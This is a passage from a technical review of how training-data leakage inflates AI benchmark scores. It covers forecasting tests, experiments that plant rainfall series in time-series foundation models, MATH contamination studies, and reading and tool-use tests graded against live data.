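Zhang and Stadie tested five released models, with GPT-5 as the control. They used questions that resolved between January 2025 and July 2026 and divided them at July 2025. The last column gives the smallest leak the comparison could reliably detect.

| Model | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Smallest detectable leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
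| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |

No corrected gap is significantly above zero. The correction is about 0.04 in every row because that was GPT-5's own gap. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, before any of these questions resolved, but the usual check would have made it look more contaminated than four of the five models it was compared with.

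These results don't rule out leakage in the five models. The smallest detectable leaks are as large as most of the gaps that led to the investigation. Qwen3.5's training data may also extend well past July 2025, and equally strong leakage on both sides of the dividing line would cancel out. The corrected gaps of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are significantly below zero, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a perfect match for them.

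Zhang and Stadie found no significant jump at the models' own cutoffs for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 when the controls came from other companies. They then compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts from two related models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1. Those forecasts had been submitted to ForecastBench before the outcomes existed, so they were free of leakage. In this comparison, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

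The GPT-5.5 result is the best evidence of leakage in the study, but it is not strong. Only 60 of the questions resolved before the cutoff. The same method produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where no model had a cutoff. Widening the window to 120 days on either side lowered GPT-5.5's jump to 0.061, with an interval starting at 0.024. Jia also found that GPT-5.5's recall of market outcomes ended in June 2025, six months before the date of the jump, although a model's recall of elections or court cases can extend to later dates than its recall of market movements.

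The search did work on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems where others had already documented contamination. GPT-4o's success rate had an excess drop of 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had one of 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at the other dates tested.

### Prices and temperatures

Zhang and Stadie left ForecastBench's weather, share-price and economic questions out of their main analyses. The theorem still covers such questions, because it allows honest performance to change over time for any reason. The size of those changes depends on the data and on what the prompt contains.

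The age of a model's training data matters a great deal if the model has to recall a current share price from memory. Suppose a share typically moves 1.5% a day and the model's best guess is the last price it saw in training. Random daily moves add up with the square root of time, so the model's typical error is about 7% a month after the cutoff and 24% after a year. A tester can remove most of this effect by putting the latest price in the prompt and asking only whether the price will rise or fall. Even a well-informed forecaster does little better than chance on that question, so a calibrated model that hasn't seen the answers should have a Brier score of about 0.25 on both sides of the cutoff. If a model scores 0.20 before and 0.25 after over thousands of questions, leakage is by far the most likely explanation. The theorem requires outside information to support this conclusion, and here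 that information is that the task is nearly impossible.

Changes in the market can still be mistaken for a leak. In Li and colleagues' earnings test, GPT-5.6 Sol's average forecast error rose from 0.14% of the share price before its cutoff to 0.30% after. By the usual check, this would count as a large leak. But the error of their older control model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose by slightly more on the same companies and quarters, because the later results were harder for both models to predict.

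The share-ranking test described in the previous section shows that a control doesn't always reveal why scores fell after a cutoff. Before their cutoffs, the four newer models' rankings of US assets had a correlation with actual returns only 0.047 higher than that of the older model used as the control. Afterwards, it was 0.284 lower. No longer being able to recall returns could explain why the newer models lost their advantage, but not why they then did so much worse than the older model, unless they had been that much worse at ranking all along. Three of the four had only three months of data after the cutoff, so most of the change more likely came from the newer models favouring a kind of share that did poorly that summer.

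*MemTrial* (2026) found a similar problem in a test where models divide money among asset classes. Given only a date, all the models could recall returns from before their cutoffs, but hardly any from after. Hiding the dates should have blocked this recall, but GPT-4.1 mini still beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points after. The gap was smaller with the dates shown: the model was 0.08 points ahead before the cutoff and 0.08 behind after. It may have recognized the periods from the figures, or its choices may just have suited the earlier markets.

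A better design compares two versions of a model on the same days, so that market conditions are identical. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this with families of models whose training data ends in different years. It predicts returns from each year's headlines twice, once with the version trained only on text from before that year and once with the newest version, which has seen later text. Using the newest version raised average returns from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in one family, from 28.3 to 33.0 in another and from 5.9 to 9.7 in a third. Exposure to later text may inflate results more in large commercial models, since the small models of this type that Qian and colleagues tested showed no sign of having memorized individual figures.

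Outdated training data should matter least for daily temperatures. Over land, the climate has warmed by about 0.03 °C a year since the 1970s, while a single day can easily be 5 °C warmer or colder than normal. A model's training data on a town's climate will hardly be out of date a year after the cutoff. If the model's errors on single days grew sharply after the cutoff, outdated data would be a poor explanation.

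The tester still has to account for difficulty, which changes with the seasons and can drift from year to year, as a rainfall experiment in the next section shows. With weather data, a naive baseline can serve as the control. Leakage can't affect its score. It doesn't correct for the model's knowledge being less recent after the cutoff, but this matters little when recent knowledge gives the model almost no advantage. In an invented example, a model's average error rises from 2.0 °C before its cutoff to 2.9 °C after, while the error of a forecast based on past averages for the same days rises from 3.0 to 3.2 °C. The model's error rises by 0.9 °C and the baseline's by 0.2 °C, so 0.7 °C is a reasonable estimate of how much leakage reduced the model's error before the cutoff.

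A naive baseline would be a bad control for unemployment or interest rates. Training data that explains why a central bank has been raising rates gives a model a real advantage over the baseline, and that advantage fades as the reasons change. The model's lead can therefore shrink after the cutoff even if it had not memorized any of the earlier values. The same caution applies to tests that mix many kinds of series, such as LEAF, so LEAF's 147% gap between old and new data cannot be treated as a measure of contamination.

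## Experiments that plant test data in training

An experimenter who knows exactly which numbers a model trained on can measure leakage directly instead of inferring it from a change in scores over time. Developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so apart from experiments like Zhang and Stadie's twin language models, most evidence of this kind comes from time-series foundation models. Several developers of these models have published their training data, and the models are small enough to retrain. Searching training data for a rainfall reading in a table is also easier than searching it for a fact that thousands of web pages may paraphrase.

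Chronos, a family of such models from Amazon, is especially useful here because it works almost like a language model. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, describe how they convert a series of numbers into tokens:

1. Divide every value by the average size of the values in the input.
2. Replace each result with the nearest of a fixed set of values, each of which is a token.
3. Train an ordinary language model, mainly Google's T5, to predict the next token.

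By default, the fixed values run from about −15 to 15 times the average, according to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025). Suppose there are 3,001 of them, evenly spaced. For a share with an average price of €50, they are 50 cents apart, so €52.10 becomes €52.00 and €52.40 becomes €52.50. For a rain gauge with an average of 3 mm a day, they are 0.03 mm apart, but the highest is 45 mm, so a daily total of 60 mm becomes 45 mm.

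Chronos assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability. A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and 40% gives 0.92. Language models use the same loss in pretraining. But Chronos receives no dates, place names or other text, so it can recall a series only from the series' earlier values.

### Rain gauges inside and outside the training files

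Chronos's training files include daily rainfall from the US Historical Climatology Network, a set of weather stations with long, high-quality records. Many neighbouring gauges report to the same national archive but don't appear to be in the training files. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared Chronos's forecasts for the two groups of stations. In each test, the model received 512 days of rainfall and forecast the next 64.

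Yang and colleagues searched the training files for every day of the 300 test periods from the network's gauges. They found 299 periods in full and dropped the other, which had one day missing. Their evidence that the neighbouring gauges are absent from the training data is weaker, because it comes only from the list of datasets.

The typical neighbouring gauge was 39 km from one in the training files, close enough to record many of the same storms. The comparison therefore measures what Chronos gained from training on a gauge's own record, beyond anything it learned from nearby gauges. It excludes the benefit of knowing American rainfall in general, which should help equally with both groups.

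The table gives the average loss, summed over the forecast, for the version of Chronos with 46 million parameters (adjustable weights). A lower loss is better.

| Gauges | Period | In the training files? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology network | 2010–2014 | Yes | 139.69 |
| Neighbouring | 2010–2014 | No | 134.65 |
| Neighbouring | From June 2024 | No, too recent | 124.43 |

The loss in the first row was about 5 higher than in the second. It would have been lower if training on a gauge had helped and the two groups had been equally hard to forecast, but they were not equally hard. Yang and colleagues measured difficulty without a model, by dividing the average rainfall in the 64 forecast days by the usual change from one day to the next. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the difference to 3.15, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. A negative difference would favour the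 gauges in the training files, so their largest advantage within this interval is 6.46, or 4.8% of the neighbouring gauges' average loss.

This upper limit was between 4.8% and 5.2% for the four versions of Chronos they tested, which have 20 to 709 million parameters. It rose to between 5.2% and 5.7% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. To check the adjustment, they ran five models from three other families whose published training data doesn't list any of these gauges. Those models also had higher losses on the climatology network's gauges. Using them as controls instead of adjusting for difficulty gave a limit of 5.8%.

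A leak that gave an advantage of 5% could still change the order of models on a leaderboard. It would raise the average probability that the 46-million version gave to the correct token from about 12.6% to 13.9%, and would lower the loss by nearly three times as much as moving from the 201-million to the 709-million version. The study would have reliably detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. The upper limit is lower than that only because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

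### Later rainfall was easier to forecast

Only rainfall from after Chronos's release is certain to be absent from its training data, but Yang and colleagues rejected it as a comparison because it was easier to forecast. As the table shows, the loss on neighbouring gauges was about 10 lower from June 2024 onward than in 2010–2014, although neither set was in the training files. That drop is about twice the difference of 5 between the two groups of gauges in 2010–2014.

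A tester who compared the first and last rows would find a loss about 12% higher on data that Chronos had trained on, and might conclude that the training had made its forecasts worse. The same change in difficulty could also hide a real leak. If training on the older records had lowered their loss by 7%, the older and newer records from neighbouring gauges would have looked about equally easy to forecast.

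Yang and colleagues had planned for this problem by checking, before they ran any model, whether a simple statistic, such as the share of dry days, could tell two groups of records apart. They rejected a comparison if one group had the higher value in more than 60% of random pairs. The two groups from 2010–2014 passed at 53.5%, but both comparisons with the later data narrowly failed, at 60.2% and 60.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in rainfall over the decade. The season may also have contributed, because a forecast that follows 512 days of data starting in June 2024 can't begin before late October 2025.

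### Accuracy measures that hardly depend on the model

Yang and colleagues report their results as losses because two common accuracy measures were almost useless on this data, in which about 73% of the days were dry. One of them, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), is the average miss of the model's median forecast divided by the usual day-to-day change. Suppose one model gives a 20% chance of rain tomorrow and another gives 45%. Both chances are below 50%, so both median forecasts are 0 mm. If 8 mm falls, both miss by 8 mm, although the second model gave rain a much higher probability.

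The 46-million-parameter version of Chronos had a MASE of 0.6398, the same to four decimal places as a forecast of no rain on any day. Each larger version had the same MASE as the smallest on at least 97% of the test periods. The other measure, weighted quantile loss, compares nine points of the forecast distribution with the outcome, and its typical value also matched that of a no-rain forecast. Chronos's own loss, however, was about 8% lower for the largest version than for the smallest.

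Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with TIME, their benchmark of 50 datasets. On highly variable series, models often produced nearly flat forecasts, which could still get competitive scores. One forecast had a MASE of 0.662 but missed every distinct spike in the series.

A tester can catch this by also scoring a forecast of no rain and by checking that a clearly better model gets a better score. Asking for the probability of rain avoids the problem. If it rains, forecasts of 20% and 45% get Brier scores of 0.64 and 0.30.

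### How many copies it takes

Yang and colleagues planted rainfall records in new training data to find out how much repetition a model needs before it memorizes a series. They took 180 records, each 576 days long, and planted each one 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times among 8,000 others. A third went in as exact copies, a third as near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99, and a third only in blends with other records. Each model then trained on the collection ten times, which gave it 10 to 320 exposures to each planted record.

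Training on rainfall improves forecasts for all rain gauges, so the researchers compared the planted records with 400 records they had left out. They counted planting as detectable if at least four of the ten records in a group showed a larger improvement than 95% of the left-out records, or if the group's average improvement was significantly larger than that of the left-out records. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which planting was detectable.

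| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

The minimum in this experiment was 10 exposures, so Yang and colleagues repeated it for two models and measured the losses after every pass. Exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos model and after 9 in TimesFM 1.0.

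The original training of Chronos included far less repetition. Yang and colleagues estimate from its published sampling procedure that each day of a gauge's record appeared about 1.2 times unmixed and about six times in blends. The training segments started at random dates, so any particular 576-day period had about a 1 in 550 chance of appearing exactly. This would explain why training on a gauge gave no detectable advantage. It would also explain why four standard methods for detecting training data did no better than chance on the real gauges, although they identified exact copies almost perfectly after 320 exposures.

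The evidence about a single exposure is limited. One of ten exact copies stood out in the larger Chronos and none did in TimesFM, but with so few records the true shares could be as high as 45% and 31%. The thresholds may also be too low for real pretraining. The planted records made up 19% of the training data and came at the end of training, so no later training could overwrite them.

### Larger effects in other experiments

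Other experiments have found bigger advantages from leakage. In the stock-index experiment by Meyer and colleagues, training on related indices reduced the error during the 2020 crash by about 12%. The advantage disappeared after 1 May, when the average error was 108.3 without the extra data and 108.7 with it. Individual runs before that date ranged from 37% better to 5% worse.

All ten runs forecast the same crash, which hit every major stock market at once, so they provide little evidence about ordinary months. Meyer and colleagues also chose the leaked models' settings partly by how well those models forecast other indices in late 2020, but chose the clean models' settings by forecasts for late 2019. Some of the 12% may therefore come from the settings.

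In *GIFT-Eval*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) retrained Moirai on data that did not overlap with their benchmark and compared it with the original. According to Meyer and colleagues, the large original had an average error of 33% on medium-length forecasts of Seattle traffic at five-minute intervals, while the large retrained version had an error of 85%. The small original had an error of 75%, and the small retrained version 77%. On medium-length forecasts of taxi traffic in Shenzhen, the original did slightly worse than the retrained model at all three sizes.

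Meyer and colleagues calculate average advantages of 8, 15 and 29 percentage points for short, medium and long forecasts. Those averages are unreliable because their table gives the same six pairs of results for two different datasets.

The Seattle result may not contradict the planting experiment, in which Moirai memorized nothing. Yang and colleagues tested only the small version because they found no setting at which the large one trained stably, and the small version had only a slight advantage in Seattle. The experiments may also measure different things. Yang and colleagues describe the data that Aksu's team removed as the benchmark's training portions, which come before the test periods. If so, the original Moirai had learned the usual traffic pattern on the same roads, which would help it forecast the test days without having memorized them.

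Leakage probably doesn't explain all the recent progress of these models. Qiao and colleagues chose datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used, and newer versions of Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai still beat the older ones. This is weaker evidence than a test on data from after the models' release, since a newer model could have trained on some of those datasets.

Even one copy of a test in the training data can measurably lower a language model's loss on that test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. By fitting a curve to the test losses of the models trained on no copies, they estimated that no amount of training without the test would bring the loss below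 3.594. Nearly all the models trained on one or more copies had a lower loss than that. The exact limit is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 344 million parameters.

The share of correct answers hardly changed with up to 10 copies of the test data in training, then rose sharply at around 100. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the share fell back to almost zero. A single copy clearly affected the loss but hardly changed the share of correct answers, which is the score a leaderboard would show.

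The results for MATH and the rain gauges are compatible. A model trained on a full copy of MATH sees every complete problem and solution, while Chronos almost never trained on a complete test period. The comparisons also differ. Ordinary web text contains few competition solutions, so one copy of the test may lower the loss partly by teaching the model their notation and style. In the rain-gauge study, Chronos had already learned from thousands of similar records, which helped it on both groups.

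### Chat models

The 5% limit can't be applied to chat models. Chronos has to recognize a series from its values, but a user can ask a chat model for a company's share price on a given date. GPT-5 often picked the right price in FinDendro. Chat models are also much larger than any model in these experiments, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

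Repetition is probably greater too, at least for well-known figures. Hundreds of articles may report the same inflation release, and many of them can appear in a single pass through a model's training data. In the larger Chronos model, eight copies in one pass had a detectable effect, while one copy in each of ten passes did not. This weakly suggests that duplicates within a pass matter most, since the two conditions used different records.

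Rainfall on an ordinary day at a small weather station most closely resembles the data in Yang and colleagues' study. Few web pages mention it, so the reading may appear in a chat model's training data once or not at all. An old weather test might therefore leak much less than an old test of share prices, but nobody has yet planted daily weather readings in a chat model's training data to test this.

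## Tests that ask models to read and describe fresh data

Reading and fetching tests measure whether a model can find a number, calculate with it and describe it correctly. They need no forecast, because the answer already exists when the model starts. Dates and counts are easy to grade, but paragraphs are much harder.

### Questions about long tables

*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which uses share records from Eastmoney, a Chinese financial website, weather records from Open-Meteo, and synthetic number lists. A typical prompt contains one table and one question, about 27,000 tokens in all. The model chooses from eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5%.

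Retrieval questions require finding a single entry, such as the first date on which a share closed at 61.76 yuan. Comparison questions add a condition, as in finding the date with the highest air pressure among days with less than 9% cloud cover. Summary questions require a count or an average over many rows, such as the number of days a share closed above its opening price. Each feed has 1,000 questions of each type. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the larger models.

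| Model | Retrieval, shares | Retrieval, weather | Comparison, shares | Comparison, weather | Summary, shares | Summary, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 15.4 | 33.0 | 64.2 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.5 | 10.9 | 22.5 | 35.8 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.8 | 19.8 | 14.8 | 29.8 | 17.0 | 16.1 |

Three undergraduates scored 100% on all six. Most models did worse on longer tables, and worse again when the experimenters added columns irrelevant to the question.

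These scores date from early 2025 and are now out of date. They also leave out the models that were then best at multi-step problems. Li, Chen and colleagues skipped OpenAI's o1 because the input alone would have cost about $3,960, and DeepSeek-R1 because its interface was down. Later models do much better on related tasks, such as the weather-report and web-search tests described below, though those tests use different questions.

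The weather retrieval scores look odd, even as history. GPT-4o got 64.2% on questions that required it to filter the rows and then find an extreme value, but only 15.4% when it just had to find the first day that met a threshold. GLM-4-Long, a Chinese model for long inputs, scored 8.4% on the retrieval questions, about four standard errors below chance, which is too low to come from guessing. The model may often have failed to name an option, or it may have understood the questions differently from whoever wrote the answer key. For example, if a table starts on a 25 °C day, the day the temperature "first reached" 20 °C could be the first row or the first day it climbed back to 20 °C after a cold spell. The undergraduates' perfect scores count against this second explanation, since the students evidently understood the questions as intended.

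### Letting a program work out the answers

Li, Chen and colleagues labelled the answers by hand, but a short program could have calculated them. Here is a week of data for Tarnwick, the made-up company from earlier sections.

| Day | Open | Close | Value traded (€ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €60.10 | €60.80 | 410 |
| Tuesday | €60.90 | €60.20 | 655 |
| Wednesday | €60.30 | €61.00 | 380 |
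| Thursday | €61.10 | €61.40 | 720 |
| Friday | €61.40 | €61.10 | 590 |

- When did the share first close at €61 or more? The program goes down the rows and stops at the first match, which is Wednesday.
- Of the three days with the most trading by value, which had the lowest close? It sorts by the last column, keeps three rows and takes the smallest close, which is Tuesday's.
- On how many days did the share close above its opening price? It counts the rows that meet the condition and gets three.

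A line or two of code can compute each answer, and the same code works on every table, so a tester can rebuild the whole test from that morning's data. Human labellers would have to start again each time, and they make mistakes. NumericBench has 6,000 share and weather questions, so a 1% labelling error rate would leave 60 wrong answers in the key. Those errors hardly matter when models score 15%, but when a model scores 98%, they could account for half of its apparent mistakes.

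A program's mistakes are rarer, but each one can affect many answers. If the programmer writes "more than 61" instead of "at least 61", the first answer above changes to Thursday, and every other answer where a value exactly equals the threshold also changes. Checking a few dozen answers by hand for each template, including some of these borderline cases, would catch most such errors.

### Descriptions without a model answer

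People often want a description of data rather than a single number. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) introduces Quintd, a program that downloads records from public sources for five writing tasks. The tasks are to write a weather forecast from OpenWeather data, a report on an ice hockey game, a description of a mobile phone, a caption for a chart of health statistics, and a short text about a Wikidata entry. Nobody writes reference texts for comparison, so making a new test takes no longer than downloading the data. The first set, from the winter of 2023–24, had 100 test records for each task.

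There are no reference texts, so somebody has to compare every output with the data. Kasner and Dušek paid 100 people to mark the words that were incorrect, impossible to check against the data, misleading or otherwise faulty, and had GPT-4 do the same. The table gives the share of texts in which the human annotators found at least one error, and the share in which GPT-4 did. The first three models are open and have 7 billion parameters each.

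| Model | Human annotators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 94.0% |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 93.0% |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 89.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% |

Weather was the hardest subject, averaging more than eight errors per text. Some errors had simple causes. For instance, the models guessed the units when the data didn't include them.

The human annotators and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words, but they marked the same kind of error on only about 6%. Random marking at the same rates would have produced an overlap of about 2%, so their agreement was above chance but still low. Pairs of human annotators also agreed weakly about individual words. Agreement was better on the number of errors in a text, and better still on averages for a whole subject. The marks can therefore support a claim that one model makes more errors than another, but a single mark is weak evidence that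 a particular word is wrong.

### Checking the annotators

Low agreement could mean that one side was right and the other wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) examined this using newly downloaded data on weather, phones and football. They chose paid annotators with a qualification test, then reviewed 108 of the annotators' marks themselves and found 49 (45%) correct. They also reviewed 216 marks by six language models and found 49.5% correct. Models and screened workers seem to be about equally unreliable, although half of the models' marks came from a different task, spotting propaganda in news articles.

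However, annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with about $500 with people. Some of the models' false alarms were pedantic, such as marking a rounded value as misleading. Others came from misreading the data, such as claiming that it contained no wind speeds when it did.

So many false marks cast doubt on the 76–86% in the Quintd study, but they don't mean that half of those texts were free of errors. The human annotators made about three marks per text on average, so even if half of the marks were wrong, many texts would still contain a real error. The annotators will also have missed some errors.

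Longer inputs probably make human annotation worse. In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), workers looked for errors in short hotel blurbs by comparing them with the descriptions they were based on. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed 60 error marks found no error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as an error. Workers would be tempted to do the same with a weather table containing thousands of values. Replacing them with a model isn't a safe fix either, because GPT-4o marked far too much of the hotel text as wrong and o3-mini marked far too little.

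By 2026, models were writing much better weather reports. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) used GPT-5.1 to count errors in texts generated from the original Quintd records. Weather texts averaged 0.76 errors for GPT-4.1, 2.53 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and 6.10 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. The judge was different in 2024, so these counts aren't strictly comparable with the earlier figure of more than eight, but a drop to below one is too large for the change of judge alone to explain.

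A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed only moderately with GPT-5.1 about individual weather texts (a correlation of 0.55) but closely about the models' averages (0.91). GPT-5.1's averages also correlated above 0.90 with those from human annotators. Song and colleagues also checked how much of the data each text covered. This check is useful because omissions don't count as errors, so a model could get a perfect score by reporting only one temperature.

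### Graders that look up the answer

In the tests described so far, the tester supplies the data. When the model fetches the data itself, the correct answer may change between runs. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) handles this by having the grader fetch the answer too. Its 231 tasks require tools such as Google Maps or Yahoo Finance, which the models reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. Of its 84 automatic checks, 48 retrieve the current value at scoring time, such as the weather in a town, the price of a future flight or the number of open issues in a software project.

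Another language model could judge the answer instead, but without live data it can't check today's flight prices. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), another tool-use test, adds that judge models can give equally correct answers different scores when one is wordier.

GPT-5 did best on MCP-Universe in 2025, completing 43.7% of all tasks and 67.5% of the financial ones. It passed 66.0% of the live checks and 61.9% of the checks with fixed answers. If models had been recalling the fixed answers, they should have done better on the fixed checks, but nine of the fifteen models with published figures did better on the live ones. The comparison is rough because the two groups of checks belong to different tasks, but it gives no sign that memory inflated the scores.

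FinSearchComp, which Hu and colleagues released in 2025, applies live grading to financial research. According to *FinFIRST* (2026), 70 finance professionals wrote and checked its 635 questions, which cover current figures, historical figures and longer investigations. Scripts recalculate the answers to the time-sensitive questions after the market closes, while the other answers stay fixed.

*LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small program to every question. The wording never changes ("the closing price on the latest trading day"), and each day the program gets the new answer from a professional data service. The models have only ordinary web search. Six recent models scored between 70.9% (Kimi K3) and 76.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Only about 110 questions are available each day, because some companies have no data on a given date. With that many questions, a score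 near 75% has a standard error of about four points, so these scores give little reason to prefer one model over another.

Results on individual questions also varied. In a separate comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of 85 questions correctly on both 14 and 16 September 2026, but eleven answers had changed from right to wrong and eleven from wrong to right.

The models' mistakes came more often from answering a slightly different question than from searching too little, which was seldom the problem. Some took the two-year Chinese government bond yield from an aggregator (1.247%) instead of the official curve (1.2439%). Others estimated the value of a day's trading in a US share by multiplying the volume by the closing price, although the shares had traded at many prices that day. For a thinly traded Hong Kong share, they reported a day without any trades as the latest session.

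Using a professional source settles which definition counts. However, the data service behind LiveSearch is proprietary, so outsiders can inspect the saved answers but can't freely rerun the programs that produced them.

### When the price moves before the check

Suppose a model looks up Tarnwick's price at 15:02 and reports €59.10. The grader checks at 15:05 and gets €59.17. The model's answer was correct at 15:02, but an exact comparison marks it wrong.

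Accepting small differences helps, but it also allows old prices to pass. If the share typically moves 1.5% in a day, the moves follow a normal distribution, and trading lasts eight and a half hours, a typical three-minute move is about 0.12%. The table shows what different tolerances would accept.

| Tolerance | Correct answers accepted after 3 minutes | Correct answers accepted after 30 minutes | Day-old prices accepted |
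|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 97% | 51% | 13% |
| 1% | Nearly all | 99% | 50% |

A tolerance of 1% is wide enough to allow for price changes while a model works for half an hour, but half of yesterday's prices would also get full marks. A model could then do quite well without looking anything up that day.

It is better to grade against the price at the moment the model looked it up. The testing program can log the time of each lookup and later request the price for that minute. It should request the price itself instead of reusing the response the model received, because the model may have looked up the wrong company. Flight prices and similar values often have no public history. For those, the grader can fetch the value just before the model starts and again when it finishes, and repeat the task if the two differ.

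Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding intraday prices. For US shares, they use prices from the last completed session. They also save each day's correct answers in a dated file and grade each run against the file for its own day. Grading Monday's run against Thursday's prices would make nearly every share price look wrong.

*FinanceHarness* (2026) instead keeps the data fixed. Models search a saved collection of more than 100 million articles and can't open anything published after a set date. Like FutureSearch's saved web pages, the collection makes the test repeatable, but only until new models have learned about events after that date in training.

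### What freshness adds when the answer is in the prompt

Fresh data matters for lookups. When Wang and colleagues resubmitted each day's correct answers the next day, about 61% failed. A leaked copy of the answers would soon be of little use, except for values that rarely change. For example, the answer to one question about a Chinese deposit rate had been 1.30% since January.

When the table is in the prompt, the effect of freshness is harder to find. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that collects Wikipedia tables about events after a chosen date or from pages created since then. Six open models wrote statements about 100 tables from February to May 2025 and about tables from an older benchmark that was public before any of the models were trained. Both sets had the same mix of subjects, mostly sport. An automatic checker, TAPEX, scored the models slightly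 lower on the fresh tables, by at most 3.8 percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. When the fresh tables were instead spread evenly across sport, politics, culture and other subjects, four of the six models scored significantly worse than on the old benchmark in the main version of the test. Most of the apparent effect of freshness therefore came from the change in subjects.

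Human annotators even found fewer errors in the statements about fresh tables. Across four models and 50 tables from each set, they marked 539 errors for the old tables and 444 for fresh ones with the same mix of subjects. Onderková and colleagues explain this partly by noting that the models attempted more counts and rankings on the old tables, apparently following patterns they had seen before, and kept to simple facts on the new ones, such as which qualifying group France was in. TAPEX is also a poor guide here, since its scores correlated at only 0.11 with the annotators' marks, compared with 0.53 for a Llama model acting as judge.

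NumericBench also shows no sign that knowing real share prices helped GPT-4o. The model's retrieval score was 41.7% on synthetic lists of numbers, which it can't have memorized, and 37.5% on real share records. The synthetic lists were much shorter, though, which made them easier.

Even when the data is fresh, a model can benefit from practice with the format. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 1,100 weather examples, with texts written by a larger model, drawn from 100 OpenWeather records that were not in the test. The model's average fell from 6.10 errors per text to 2.01. Training the same model on short facts from an encyclopedic database instead raised the average to 16.66. A developer could use weather training to get the same kind of improvement on any test that uses OpenWeather's layout, however recent the readings. The improvement would be real, but it might disappear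 with another weather service's files.

Practice can improve scores on tool-use tests in the same way. In MCP-Universe, models often failed to get a share price because they gave Yahoo Finance the same start and end date, which its tool doesn't accept. When Luo and colleagues let models try out the tools beforehand, Claude 4.0 Sonnet's success rate on financial tasks rose from 55% to 62.5%, but GPT-4.1's didn't improve.

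Testers who only want to rule out memorized answers can change a few values in an old table instead of using a live feed. Changing Tarnwick's Wednesday close from €61.00 to €60.40, for example, moves the first close of at least €61 to Thursday. A model that keeps giving the original answers to questions like this is probably recalling them. Testing whether models can handle the market holidays, missing readings and days without trades in real feeds still requires real data, but the data can be old.

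## Forecasts recorded before the outcome is known

A forecasting test needs outcomes that the model can't have seen, whereas a reading test can use old data. The surest way to get such outcomes is to record each forecast and wait for the result. ForecastBench does this for data feeds and prediction markets, and Zhao and colleagues do it for US economic statistics. LEAF, by Tan and colleagues, instead replays recent months after they have ended, so its results depend on how well its filters keep out later information.

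### ForecastBench's results on data feeds and on markets

ForecastBench takes half its questions from data feeds and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and it reports a separate score for each half. It compares models with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that the median superforecaster forecast clearly beat the best language model, while the top models did about as well as the median forecast in a survey of ordinary people.

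Most of the superforecasters' lead has since disappeared. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces the top of the leaderboard as it stood on 20 April 2026. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, on which higher is better and forecasting 50% on every question scores 50.

| Forecaster | Data-feed questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 63.9 | 80.3 | 70.9 |
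| Cassi AI's system | 61.5 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 61.8 | 75.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 67.2 |
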